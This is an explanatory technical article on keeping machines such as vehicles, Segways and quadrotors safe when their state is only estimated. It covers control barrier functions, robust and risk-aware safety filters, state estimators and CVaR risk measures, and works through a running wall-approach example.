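# Risk-aware and robust control under partial state observation with known dynamics

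## What it means to stay safe when the state is only estimated

Safety-critical control keeps a machine out of dangerous states while it does its job. For example, it keeps a car at a distance from the car in front, a drone clear of a wall, or a self-balancing scooter upright. Most of its theory assumes that the controller knows the machine's exact position and speed at every instant. Real controllers have only sensor readings, which are noisy, arrive at intervals and often leave out quantities that matter, so software has to estimate the state. Control under partial observation is the study of which safety guarantees still hold when the controller relies on such estimates. The methods described here assume that the designer knows the dynamics, the rule that gives the machine's next state from its present state and the control input.

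In this field, safety requires that bad things never happen, while a separate property, liveness, requires that good things eventually do. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace this notion of safety to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced it in 1977 for the correctness of programs. A parked vehicle is safe but does nothing useful, so in practice engineers start with a controller that does something useful and add safety to it.

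### A vehicle, a wall and a sensor

A vehicle drives in a straight line toward a wall at x = 2 metres. Its *state* is the set of quantities that, together with the inputs, determine how it evolves. If the controller can set the velocity directly, the position x is the whole state. Most machines need more state variables. The two-wheeled Segway in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) has four: position, forward velocity, pitch angle and pitch rate.

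Much of the literature writes the dynamics in *control-affine* form:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f(x) is the motion the machine would have with no input, and g(x)u is the effect of the input u. The functions f and g can be arbitrarily nonlinear in x, but u enters only to the first power, which matters a good deal for computation. For the vehicle, f = 0 and g = 1, so dx/dt = u.

A position sensor returns a *measurement* z = x + error. Observation can be partial even without this noise, because a position sensor doesn't measure speed and sensors are often slower than the controllers that use them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a quadrotor drone whose object detection processes about 30 camera frames per second while its flight controller runs about 200 times per second, so the controller makes most of its decisions without a new image.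 From the measurements and past inputs, software computes either a *state estimate*, which is a single best guess written x̂, or a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over the vehicle's possible positions.

The *safe set* is the set of states x where the safety margin h(x) is at least zero. For the wall, h(x) = 2 − x, which is the distance left. The set is *forward invariant* if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it, and the control literature treats a system as safe exactly when its safe set is forward invariant.

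### The barrier condition

Forward invariance is a property of whole trajectories, and computing all of them is impractical for most machines. In the 1940s, Nagumo found a local test. Provided the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, the set is invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every boundary point. For the vehicle, this means only that the velocity must not be positive at x = 2. A controller built on that test alone could drive at full speed up to the wall and stop instantly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that control laws of this kind are discontinuous and may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth at the boundary. Some earlier barrier methods instead required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. That is also safe, but it would prevent the vehicle from ever moving toward the wall,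 since doing so reduces h.

The *control barrier function* sits between these extremes. It requires

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h is large and the margin may fall quickly. At the boundary the right-hand side is zero and the condition coincides with Nagumo's. Formally, h is a control barrier function if at every state some allowed input satisfies the inequality. Any sufficiently smooth (Lipschitz continuous) controller that satisfies it then keeps the safe set forward invariant. The converse also holds for closed and bounded safe sets: if any controller at all can keep the system inside, then h meets the condition there for some α. The test is therefore not stricter than the problem itself.

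*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses the linear choice α(h) = ah in its implemented constraint. If dh/dt ≥ −ah, then h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−at), which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

For the vehicle dh/dt = −u, so the condition reads −u ≥ −α(2 − x), or

u ≤ α(2 − x)

This is a speed limit that decreases as the remaining distance shrinks. With a = 1 per second, it is 1 m/s at x = 1, 0.5 m/s at x = 1.5 and 0.1 m/s at x = 1.9. A larger a delays braking and makes it harsher. A vehicle travelling at 1 m/s with a = 5 keeps its speed until x = 1.8 and then has to decelerate at 5 m/s², compared with 1 m/s² when a = 1.

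A *safety filter* imposes this limit on a controller that somebody designed for another purpose. (The word has nothing to do with the Kalman and particle filters below, which estimate states.) At each instant the safety filter takes the proposed input u_nom and solves

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² over u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Because the dynamics are control-affine, the constraint is linear in u. The problem is then a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve fast enough to run inside a control loop. With a single constraint and no limits on the input, the solution has a closed formula. For the vehicle, it is the smaller of u_nom and α(2 − x). If the driver asks for a steady 1 m/s and α = 1, the vehicle keeps that speed until x = 1. From there the remaining distance decays exponentially, to 37 cm after one second and 5 cm after three. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues applied the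 same construction, in simulation, to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

The vehicle on a line is an unusually easy case because it can always stop by choosing u = 0. If the input were acceleration instead of velocity, dh/dt = −(speed) would not contain the input, and a fast vehicle close to the wall might not be able to brake in time. When safety and actuator limits conflict, the quadratic program may have no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for linear dynamics in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. Finding an h that is valid for a given machine is often the hard part.

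### The same rule with a wrong position

So far we have used the true state x. The running example shows how simply replacing x with its estimate x̂ can fail to keep the system safe.

Suppose the estimate is always 0.4 m too low, x̂ = x − 0.4. The safety filter enforces u ≤ a(2 − x̂), which in terms of the true position is u ≤ a(2.4 − x), so the barrier is 0.4 m behind the wall. With a = 1 and a requested speed of 1 m/s, braking begins when x̂ = 1, at a true position of 1.4 m. The filter computes each speed limit correctly from the estimate, but the vehicle still reaches the wall about 0.9 seconds later, moving at 0.4 m/s with its estimate at 1.6 m.

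Cosner and colleagues ran almost exactly this test on their Segway, with h = 2 − x, a requested speed of 1 m/s and a version of the quadratic program adapted to the Segway's balancing dynamics. In simulation, they added a constant error of −0.4 m to the position estimate, and the true position left the safe set after 3 seconds while the estimated position stayed inside. The same thing happened on the physical machine after 6.7 seconds. This second result is more telling because the error arose naturally in the onboard tracking camera that supplied the position, rather than being added deliberately.

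The built-in tolerance of barrier controllers does not help here, because it depends on the computed margin. Outside the safe set h is negative, so the barrier condition requires a positive dh/dt, which pushes the system back. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical benefit when noise or modelling errors force a system out. But at the wall the computed margin is still 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 m, so the controller continues to allow forward motion.

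### How filters estimate the state

A well-designed controller seldom relies on a raw measurement alone. It runs a *Bayes filter*, which updates a belief about the state by repeating two steps. The prediction step uses the dynamics to work out where the vehicle might be now, given where it might have been and the input it received. The correction step multiplies the predicted belief by the likelihood of the new measurement at each candidate state, then rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. On a continuous state space, any implementation has to approximate the belief, and *Differentiable Particle Filters* (2018) distinguishes filters by the approximation they use.

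A *Kalman filter* represents the belief by a Gaussian, the bell curve, which a mean and a variance describe completely (a mean vector and a covariance matrix when the state has several components). One cycle for the vehicle looks like this:

- **Start.** The belief has mean 1.0 m and variance 0.03 m².
- **Predict.** The vehicle drives at 0.5 m/s for one second, so the mean moves to 1.5 m. Random slippage adds 0.01 m² of variance, for a total of 0.04.
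- **Correct.** A sensor whose noise also has variance 0.04 m² reads 1.7 m. Prediction and reading are equally reliable, so each gets weight one half. The new mean is 1.6 m and the variance drops to 0.02 m², a standard deviation of 14 cm.

Prediction widens the belief and correction narrows it. When the dynamics and the sensor are linear and the noise is Gaussian, these steps give the exact belief. For other systems, engineers commonly use the *extended Kalman filter*, which replaces the equations with linear approximations around the current mean, so the Gaussian it produces only approximates the belief.

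A single bell curve describes some situations poorly. If the vehicle's only sensor measures the distance to a post at x = 1, but not which side of the post the vehicle is on, a reading of 0.5 m fits x = 0.5 and x = 1.5 equally well. The vehicle is almost certainly not at the average of these, x = 1.0, and a safety filter that used the average would allow 1 m/s when the safe limit might be half that.

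A *particle filter* handles this by keeping a cloud of sample states, each weighted by its plausibility. *Particle Filter Made Simple* (Dhayalkar, 2025) breaks the cycle into three operations. The filter first moves every particle according to the dynamics, adding random noise to each. It then weights each particle by how likely the new measurement would be if that particle were the true state. Finally, it resamples by drawing a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so implausible particles tend to disappear and plausible ones multiply. Without resampling, almost all the weight ends up on a few particles, and the computation spent on the rest is wasted. In the example with the post, the cloud would split into two clumps and stay split until a later measurement distinguished between them.

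Neither filter removes a constant bias that its sensor model leaves out. If the sensor always reads 0.4 m low and the Kalman filter's model assumes errors that average to zero, the mean settles about 0.4 m below the true value. The computed variance does not reveal the bias, because in the linear case its formula does not use the readings. The filter computes the same 14 cm uncertainty whether or not the sensor is biased.

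### Two meanings of "safe enough"

A controller that has only an estimate of the state, or a belief over it, cannot check whether h(x) ≥ 0. Engineers replace this condition in one of two ways.

The *robust* approach assumes a bound on the estimation error and requires safety for every state within that bound. If x̂ is never more than 0.4 m off, the true position may be as far along as x̂ + 0.4, so the speed limit becomes u ≤ a(1.6 − x̂). In the case that went wrong above, this equals the correct limit, u ≤ a(2 − x). Cosner and colleagues used a bound of 0.4 m in the hardware experiment, and both the true and the estimated position of their Segway stayed in the safe set. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) describes this kind of tightening as obstacle inflation, since it has the same effect as thickening the wall. The vehicle therefore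 stops 0.4 m short of the actual wall when the estimate is exact, and 0.8 m short when the estimate is 0.4 m too high.

*Risk-aware* control uses the belief to keep the probability of being unsafe within a small, stated limit. *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (Vahs, Pek and Tumova, 2023) gives the example of a drone moving in one dimension toward a wall at x = 2, with a collision probability of at most 10%. This limit is a *chance constraint*, which requires the condition h(x) ≥ 0 to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, here with δ = 0.1. For a Gaussian belief, the mean must stay at least about 1.28 standard deviations short of the wall. With the 14 cm standard deviation from the Kalman example, the mean may advance to 1.82 m.

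That is closer than the robust limit of 1.6 m, but the two figures use different information. A Gaussian has no outer edge, so "every possible state", taken literally, would include states beyond the wall however far back the vehicle stood. This is the main reason Vahs and colleagues give for using probabilities. However, the risk-aware method depends on the distribution being right. If the risk-aware vehicle has the biased sensor and its mean advances to 1.82 m, its true position will be around 2.2 m, with a computed collision risk of 10%. A robust bound of 0.4 m would have covered that error, but would have failed just as completely against an error of 0.5 m.

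A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation but not its severity. It treats a 10% chance of touching the wall the same as a 10% chance of ending up a metre behind it. Some designers therefore constrain the average margin over the worst δ share of outcomes (the conditional value-at-risk) instead of the margin at the δ cut-off (the value-at-risk). Robust and risk-aware methods can also be combined. Jahanshahi and Chen use recorded data to compute an error bound that holds with a chosen probability, then require safety for every state inside it.

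### What "known dynamics" covers

These methods use the dynamics to compute dh/dt in the barrier condition and to move the belief forward in the prediction step of a filter. "Known" can mean any of three things.

The strictest form of known dynamics is an exact model, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, with no error term. Cosner and colleagues use this model and assume that all the uncertainty is in the measurement.

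A weaker assumption is that the model is known except for a bounded disturbance, such as a wind of limited strength. Jahanshahi and Chen make this assumption, and state that the plant dynamics are known while the full state is not. For the vehicle, suppose dx/dt = u + d, with d anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s. Allowing for the worst case lowers the speed limit by 0.1 m/s, giving u ≤ a(2 − x) − 0.1. If the designer left d out, then with a = 1 and a steady tailwind of 0.1 m/s, the vehicle would drift toward 2.1 m even with a perfect sensor.

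The third possibility is a model with random noise of known distribution. Vahs and colleagues, for example, add Gaussian noise of known covariance to the motion and the measurements. Such a model determines how fast uncertainty grows when no measurement arrives, and this growth alone can make a vehicle unsafe. Suppose the belief has mean 1.75 m and variance 0.02 m², and slippage adds 0.01 m² to the variance every second. At first the belief satisfies the 10% limit. If the sensor then stops providing measurements and the controller commands no movement, the belief spreads until, after about 1.8 seconds, more than 10% of it lies beyond the wall. To stay within the limit, the controller has to back the vehicle away from the wall, even though the vehicle may not have moved any closer to it.

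In all three cases, the guarantee covers only the disturbances or noise that the designer included in the model. If the designer assumed a wind of at most 0.1 m/s, the guarantee no longer applies at 0.2 m/s.

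## Guarding against the worst possible estimation error

Thickening the wall by 0.4 m works for the vehicle on a line because position enters its barrier condition in only one place, the distance left. On most machines, the controller also uses the estimate to compute how the machine would drift without any input and how strongly each input acts, so a wrong estimate makes those figures wrong too. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) worked out how much extra margin covers all of these errors at once. The Segway filter of Cosner and colleagues uses their result.

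### From an error bound to a penalty

The chain rule splits the rate of change of the safety margin into two parts:

dh/dt = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u

L_f h is the gradient of h times f, the rate at which the margin changes with no input. L_g h is the gradient times g, the sensitivity of that rate to the input. Moving everything in the barrier condition to one side gives

c(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x))

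and the condition becomes c(x, u) ≥ 0 at the true state x. The controller has only the estimate x̂ and a promise that x lies within a distance ε of it. It therefore needs a single input u that makes c(x, u) ≥ 0 at every x in that ball. Dean and colleagues write this condition down and then replace it, because it is hard to verify for an arbitrary h and may not lead to a convex optimisation problem, the kind that a computer can solve reliably at every control step.

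Their replacement uses Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function is a cap on its steepness: if it equals 3, then moving the state by 0.1 changes the function by at most 0.3. Suppose L_f h, L_g h and α(h) have Lipschitz constants K_f, K_g and K_α. Going from x̂ to x changes the first term of c by at most K_f ε and the last by at most K_α ε. The middle term can change by K_g ε‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is the size of the input, since any error in L_g h gets multiplied by the input. Adding the three,

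c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − (a + b‖u‖), where a = ε(K_f + K_α) and b = εK_g

(The letter a now stands for this penalty, and no longer for the slope of α.) A controller that enforces

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − (a + b‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

at the estimate therefore satisfies the ordinary barrier condition at the true state, wherever in the ball that state may be. If some input always satisfies this inequality strictly, h is a *measurement-robust control barrier function*. With ε = 0 the penalty vanishes and the ordinary condition comes back.

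For the vehicle and the wall, L_f h = 0 and L_g h = −1 everywhere. Neither varies with position, so K_f = K_g = 0 and b = 0. With α(h) = h, K_α = 1, and an error bound of 0.4 m gives a = 0.4. The condition reads −u − 0.4 ≥ −(2 − x̂), or

u ≤ 2 − x̂ − 0.4

and the vehicle stops at an estimate of 1.6 m. This is the same limit as the one from moving the wall. The Lipschitz argument wastes nothing here, because the only term that varies is a straight line and the worst case, a true position of x̂ + 0.4, can really occur.

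### When pushing harder stops helping

The b‖u‖ term matters when the same vehicle is in a corridor with walls at −1 m and 1 m, with h = 1 − x². Here L_g h = −2x, which changes sign in the middle of the corridor. Both L_g h and α(h) = 1 − x² have a Lipschitz constant of 2 between the walls, so an error bound of 0.4 m gives a = b = 0.8.

How much can the input achieve? An input of size s in the best direction adds s‖L_g h(x̂)‖ to the left-hand side, and the penalty takes away sb. The net gain is

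s(‖L_g h(x̂)‖ − b)

If ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ exceeds b, a large enough input satisfies the condition, provided the actuators can deliver it. If b is larger, increasing the input reduces the guaranteed margin. The best choice is then zero input, and the condition holds only where the system's drift satisfies it alone, that is, where L_f h(x̂) + α(h(x̂)) > a.

In the corridor, ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ = 2|x̂| is below 0.8 when the estimate is within 0.4 m of the centre. Only for these estimates could the vehicle be on either side of the centre line. Moving left raises the margin if the vehicle is right of centre and lowers it otherwise, so no movement is guaranteed to raise the margin.

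With ε = 0.4 this does no harm, because standing still satisfies the condition: near the centre 1 − x̂² is at least 0.84, more than the penalty of 0.8. With ε = 0.45 the method can fail. At x̂ = 0.4 both a and b are 0.9, b exceeds ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ = 0.8, and 0.84 is less than 0.9, so no input satisfies the condition. Yet the vehicle is somewhere between −0.05 m and 0.85 m, and it could safely stand still anywhere in that range. The failure comes from the Lipschitz constant, which assumes a slope of 2 everywhere, although 1 − x² is that steep only at the walls.

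Dean and colleagues derive a limit on tolerable error from this reasoning. At every estimate x̂, ε must be smaller than the larger of ‖L_g h(x̂)‖/K_g and (L_f h(x̂) + α(h(x̂)))/(K_f + K_α). For the corridor, the limit is about 0.41 m. They also give a sufficient condition in terms of true states, because a designer does not know in advance which estimates will occur. This condition halves the limit to about 0.21 m.

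The penalty also changes the type of optimisation problem. An ordinary safety filter has a constraint that is linear in u, whereas this one requires b‖u‖ to be no larger than a linear expression in u. The points (u, t) with ‖u‖ ≤ t form a cone, so the filter becomes a *second-order cone program*, which is still convex and can be solved at control rates. If b = 0, the filter is an ordinary quadratic program again. With a single input, ‖u‖ is |u| and two linear inequalities can replace the cone constraint, so the cone matters only for machines with several inputs.

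The safety theorem covers only Lipschitz continuous controllers, and Dean and colleagues could not show that the solution of the cone program is Lipschitz continuous. They proved this for a relaxed program, in which the solver may violate the safety constraint but incurs a large penalty for doing so. The relaxed program always has a solution, but it does not necessarily enforce safety.

### The Segway tests

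Dean and colleagues first tested the penalty on a simulated Segway whose safe set limits pitch angle and pitch rate. They subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured pitch angle. The Segway left the safe set under the ordinary safety filter but stayed inside it under the robust filter with ε = 0.2. They then replaced the sensor with a virtual camera running at 15 frames per second and a regression model, trained on 800 labelled images, that estimated position and pitch from each frame. Again, only the robust filter kept the Segway in the safe set. The estimation error in that run peaked at 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound, so the theorem did not cover it.

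Cosner and colleagues constrained a Segway's position instead of its pitch, and tested on hardware as well as in simulation. Wheel torque directly affects the Segway's acceleration but not its velocity, so L_g h is zero for h = 2 − x and the torque drops out of the penalised condition. They therefore applied the penalty to margins computed along a simulated one-second emergency manoeuvre, a construction known as a backup set. In the simulation with the 0.4 m offset, the true position left the safe set after 3 seconds without the penalty, while adding the penalty kept both the true and the estimated position inside.

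The hardware test used a modified Ninebot E+ Segway. A stereo tracking camera estimated position, while wheel encoders and an inertial sensor measured velocity, pitch and pitch rate. The team judged the velocity and pitch measurements accurate enough to need no protection. On short trials, encoder positions closely matched those from motion capture, so the team used the encoder position as ground truth outdoors. From these comparisons they chose ε = 0.4 m for the camera. An on-board computer solved the cone program 250 times per second, with a torque limit of 20 newton-metres, while the Segway drove at its top speed. The penalty kept the Segway short of the 2 m limit, which it had crossed without the penalty.

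This is decent evidence that the mechanism works on a real, unstable machine, but the paper plots only one run per controller, which is too few to estimate a failure rate. The Lipschitz constants are less reliable. The team found some by inspecting the dynamics and others by sampling states in simulation and taking the largest slope. Sampling can miss the steepest point, in which case the penalty is too small even if ε is right.

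### An error bound that shrinks

Dean and colleagues assume that a single measurement uniquely determines the state, up to the error they are guarding against. This is roughly true of the instrumented Segway, but not of a machine with only a position sensor. To recover that machine's speed, the software has to combine readings over time, using the dynamics to connect them.

An *observer* does this by running a copy of the model in software and correcting it toward the measurements. The simplest example in Agrawal and Panagou's *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) is a point mass whose input is its acceleration and whose sensor reads only position. Provided the software copy matches the machine, subtracting the observer's equations from those of the mass cancels the input and leaves an equation for the estimation error alone. A suitable correction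 gain makes that error decay exponentially, so an initial error of at most δ gives a bound M(t) proportional to δe^(−θt), where the designer chooses the rate θ.

With disturbances and sensor noise, the estimation error no longer decays to zero. For the input-to-state stable observers that Agrawal and Panagou use, the error bound M(t) is a decaying term plus a constant that depends on the largest disturbance and the largest noise.

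Their first controller keeps the estimate, rather than the state, inside a smaller set:

h(x̂) − K_h M(t) ≥ 0

where K_h is the Lipschitz constant of h. If this holds, the true margin cannot be negative. The left-hand side then acts as a barrier function for the estimate, and its rate of change involves the observer's equations instead of the machine's. Those equations are software and the controller can evaluate them exactly. There is therefore no b‖u‖ penalty, and the filter remains a quadratic program.

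Suppose the bound on the vehicle's estimation error starts at 0.4 m and halves every second. The filter lets the estimate reach 1.6 m at the start, 1.8 m after one second and 1.95 m after three. If noise keeps the bound from falling below 0.1 m, the estimate can never pass 1.9 m.

Agrawal and Panagou also partly justify the common practice of treating the estimate as the true state. With α(h) = kh, the machine may approach the boundary at a relative rate of at most k. If the error bound M(t) shrinks at least that fast, enforcing the plain barrier condition on the estimate is enough, and the controller needs neither M(t) nor K_h. But the estimate must start with a margin larger than K_h M(0), and the argument eventually fails if noise keeps M(t) from shrinking below some positive value.

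Their second controller works with any observer that supplies a bounded set containing the true state. The set can be an ellipsoid, a box or some other shape, and it may grow as well as shrink. The filter searches for one input that is safe for every state in the set, using a lower bound on the terms that do not involve u and an interval for each component of L_g h. They require each interval to lie entirely on one side of zero, which fixes the direction in which each input raises the margin. The corridor vehicle would violate this assumption near the centre line. The assumption makes the filter a quadratic program, and they prove that its solution is Lipschitz continuous if the inputs are unlimited. They had no such proof for the cone program.

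The point-mass simulation had an initial estimation error but no disturbances or noise. The ordinary filter running on the estimate still broke the safety limit, while both new controllers stayed within it. Neither new controller was consistently less cautious than the other, and what determines which is less cautious remains an open question. A second simulation added disturbances of up to 2 m/s² and position noise of up to 5 cm to a planar quadrotor flying around a circular obstacle. The quadrotor entered the obstacle region under the ordinary filter but avoided it under the second controller.

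Agrawal and Panagou then flew a small Crazyflie quadrotor in a figure of eight that would have taken it through a barrier at x = 0.5 m. With the ordinary filter, the quadrotor slowed down near the barrier but still hit it, while with their filter it stayed clear. However, the hardware test assumed that the true state lay inside the 99.8% confidence region of an extended Kalman filter, rather than using a proven error bound, and the disturbance size was estimated from hovering flights. The margin was therefore closer to a probabilistic one than to a worst-case one.

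*Observer-based Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Systems* (2021) pursues the same combination with what it calls an estimation-error-quantified observer. The term covers conventional observers whose error tends to zero, interval observers that output upper and lower limits on the state, and observers built from neural networks. Usefully, the barrier condition depends on the quantified error and not on the observer's internal workings. The paper's evidence is two numerical examples.

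### When the model is uncertain too

An observer with the wrong model is not guaranteed to converge as designed. *Barrier Pairs for Safety Control of Uncertain Output Feedback Systems* (He and Tanaka, 2022) considers linear systems with one input, one measured output, and parameters that lie within known ranges, such as a wearable robot attached to a person whose joint stiffness is uncertain.

The design produces a barrier function B and a controller that uses only the measured output. The system is considered safe when B is at most 1. The controller decreases B whenever B is between a lower threshold and 1, for every parameter value in the range and every disturbance within its bound. Once the designer has fixed a few multipliers, a convex program finds the barrier and controller with the largest possible safe region. Unlike the quadrotor method, the program includes limits on the input.

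Running this safety controller all the time would keep the robot safe but prevent it from assisting anyone. The system therefore switches it on only when needed, based on B, which depends on the hidden state. He and Tanaka build an estimator whose output is a linear function (plus a constant) of the uncertain parameters, so the largest possible value of B occurs at a corner of the parameter range. The software evaluates B at every corner, takes the maximum and adds a fixed allowance for disturbances. When this upper bound gets close to 1, the safety controller takes over, and when the bound has fallen far enough, the original controller resumes. The number of corners doubles with each uncertain parameter, so ten parameters would require 1,024 evaluations.

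In simulation, He and Tanaka tested the safety controller on a unit mass on a spring with stiffness between 9 and 11, with limits of 2 on position and speed and a reference trajectory that deliberately broke those limits. The controller stepped in before each violation, and the true B stayed below its computed bound throughout. The disturbance was a sine wave at the most damaging frequency, which is a hard test but, as they acknowledge, not the worst possible signal. The guarantee assumes that the system starts from a known rest state. An unknown start adds an error that decays exponentially.

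This method relies less on the state estimate than the other methods do. It uses the estimate to determine when to start the safety controller, but that controller's safety depends on the output-feedback design. The tradeoff is that the method switches between two controllers instead of making the smallest possible correction to one, and it applies only to linear models with one input and one output.

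### A margin that does not need the bound

All of these methods need the error bound before the controller can run. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, change the condition so that it does not appear:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ ρ(‖L_g h(x)‖), with for example ρ(y) = γ₁y + γ₂y²

The designer picks γ₁ and γ₂, builds a controller k(x) that meets this condition, and runs it on the estimate.

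An estimation error can be analyzed as an input error, because the machine receives k(x̂) instead of k(x). If k is continuous, the difference d between the two inputs is small whenever the estimation error is small. An input error of size ‖d‖ can reduce dh/dt by at most ‖L_g h‖·‖d‖. The reserve γ₁‖L_g h‖ covers this reduction as long as ‖d‖ ≤ γ₁, so the original safe set stays invariant. For larger errors, the quadratic term limits the shortfall to (‖d‖ − γ₁)²/(4γ₂), so the system may leave the safe set but stays within a slightly enlarged version of it. Earlier methods used either the linear or the quadratic term alone, and each gives only one of these two guarantees.

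The reserve is zero wherever L_g h is zero, which is where the input has no effect on the rate of change of h. So if the inputs have no limits, any ordinary control barrier function also satisfies the new condition for some input. The measurement-robust penalty does not have this property, as the corridor example showed with ε = 0.45.

For the vehicle and the wall, ‖L_g h‖ = 1, so the reserve is the constant γ₁ + γ₂. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2, the speed limit is u ≤ 1.6 − x̂, the same as in the measurement-robust method. If the estimate is 0.5 m too low, the vehicle approaches 2.1 m under either method, which is 10 cm past the wall. The measurement-robust theorem gives no guarantee in this case because it assumes an error of at most 0.4 m, while the new theorem guarantees an overrun of at most about 11 cm.

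The controllers themselves behave differently on other systems. Nanayakkara and colleagues started a one-dimensional unstable system slightly outside its safe set and increased the estimation error. Beyond a certain error, the state grew without limit under the measurement-robust controller but stayed bounded under the new one. The comparison somewhat favors the new controller, since the older theorem never covered starts outside the safe set.

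In another simulation, a wheeled robot had to stay in a corridor while following a path that left it, with estimation errors chosen to make the robot appear safer than it was. An ordinary filter and a filter with the quadratic term alone both let the robot leave the corridor at an error parameter of only 0.1. Filters with both terms kept it inside until the error parameter passed a threshold that depended on γ₁ and γ₂. The same pattern appeared on a simulated Segway, but there was no hardware test.

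The controller "does not need the bound" only in the sense that it can run without it. Without knowing the size of the error, nobody can tell whether the original or the inflated safe set applies, or how large the inflation is. Making γ₁ and γ₂ very large does not solve this. A large reserve makes k react sharply to small changes in the estimate, so the same estimation error produces a larger input error and the tolerable error can shrink. Large values also make the robot overly conservative. With both at 2 and an error parameter of 0.1, it stayed near the middle of the corridor and hardly followed its path.

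### Where the bound comes from, and what it costs

A worst-case guarantee depends on the error bound ε being valid, and the experiments above obtained theirs by measurement or assumption. Cosner and colleagues chose a value after comparing the camera with a better sensor, while Agrawal and Panagou used a confidence region. For learned sensors, Dean and colleagues propose a bound that depends on the training data. One part grows with the size of a neighbourhood around the current state, and another falls with the square root of the number of training examples in that neighbourhood. A designer can use the bound to plan data collection, gathering more images where the tolerable error is small. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning theory mostly concerns average errors and seldom errors at each point. The result behind their bound holds with high probability at a single fixed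 measurement, and extending it to a whole region takes more work. Conformal prediction, which calibrates the bound on recorded errors, is another option, but its guarantee is likewise probabilistic.

The natural response to doubt about ε is to choose a larger one, but this makes the filter more restrictive. For a robot small enough to treat as a point, a one-metre gap between two obstacles shrinks to 20 cm when ε = 0.4 m, because the filter thickens both obstacles by ε. With ε = 0.5 m the gap is closed. The robot then stops in front of an opening it could have driven through, and it stays there because the filter is working as designed. In a Delft master's thesis, *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, Van Dolderen (2025) aims to remove such deadlocks while keeping the measurement-robust condition.

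The thesis changes both parts of the penalty. First, it makes ε a function of the estimated position, so the robot keeps a smaller margin in well-observed areas than in poorly observed ones. The worst-case guarantee still holds if this local bound exceeds the local error everywhere. Second, it replaces the global Lipschitz constants with local ones. The software divides the workspace into cells, samples the slopes of the barrier terms in each cell beforehand, and at run time uses only the cells the robot could reach within two control steps.

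The second change makes a difference in the corridor example. With ε = 0.45 and an estimate of 0.4 m, the steepest slope of 1 − x² among the possible positions is 1.7, at x = 0.85. This lowers the penalty a from 0.9 to about 0.77, below the available 0.84, so the filter again permits the vehicle to stand still.

Van Dolderen also adds a supervisor program that monitors the robot's progress. When the robot stalls near a gap, the supervisor replaces the steepest slope in each cell with a lower percentile and reduces the speed limit. It restores the stricter setting once the robot is through. In simulations of a narrow gap and a cluttered room, the complete method reduced conservatism by up to 68.5% compared with the measurement-robust baseline, avoided collisions and resolved the deadlocks.

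With local bounds set at the 100th percentile, the thesis recovers the worst-case guarantee, as long as the cells cover every state the robot might be in and the sampling has found the steepest slope in each cell. Below the 100th percentile, the guarantee is lost, specifically in the tight gaps where the robot is closest to the obstacles. The percentile is computed over sampled pairs of points in a cell and does not account for how likely the robot is to be near any of them, so ignoring the steepest 5% of slopes does not mean accepting a 5% chance of collision.

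## Measuring risk in a safety constraint

A belief, unlike a worst-case error bound, makes the safety margin h a random variable with a known distribution. A *risk measure* is a rule for reducing that distribution to the single number a constraint requires. In the example below, the choice of risk measure moves the vehicle's stopping point by 90 cm.

### From the average outcome to the worst ones

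In all the definitions here, a higher margin is safer and δ is a small probability.

The *expected margin* E[h] is the average margin over all outcomes. Requiring E[h] ≥ 0 lets good outcomes make up for bad ones. The *value-at-risk* VaR_δ(h) is the highest margin that the vehicle meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ, so requiring VaR_δ(h) ≥ 0 is the same as imposing the chance constraint P(h ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

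For a continuous distribution, the conditional value-at-risk, or average margin over the worst δ share of outcomes, is

CVaR_δ(h) = E[h | h ≤ VaR_δ(h)]

Every margin in this average is at or below the VaR, so CVaR_δ(h) ≥ 0 implies the chance constraint. Finally, *worst-case CVaR* is the lowest CVaR_δ(h) among all distributions of the margin with a given mean and variance. Designers can use it when they know these two values but not the shape of the distribution.

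The signs differ between papers. Kishida (2023), in *A Risk-Aware Control*, works with the loss −h, so the bad outcomes are in the upper tail. Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020), in *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, define CVaR on the lower tail, but the optimisation formula they print is the one for the upper tail, which would average the best outcomes. Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty*, print it with the right signs. In the notation used here it reads

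CVaR_δ(h) = max over ζ of { ζ − E[max(ζ − h, 0)]/δ }

where ζ is a trial threshold. This form also covers discrete distributions, and with a finite list of sampled outcomes a solver can replace each inner maximum with linear inequalities.

Suppose the belief about the vehicle's position is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and δ = 0.1. The margin is h = 2 − x, so each condition requires the mean position to stay some number k of standard deviations short of the wall. For CVaR, k is the standard normal density at its δ-quantile, divided by δ, which here gives 0.1755/0.1 = 1.755. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in its safety filter.

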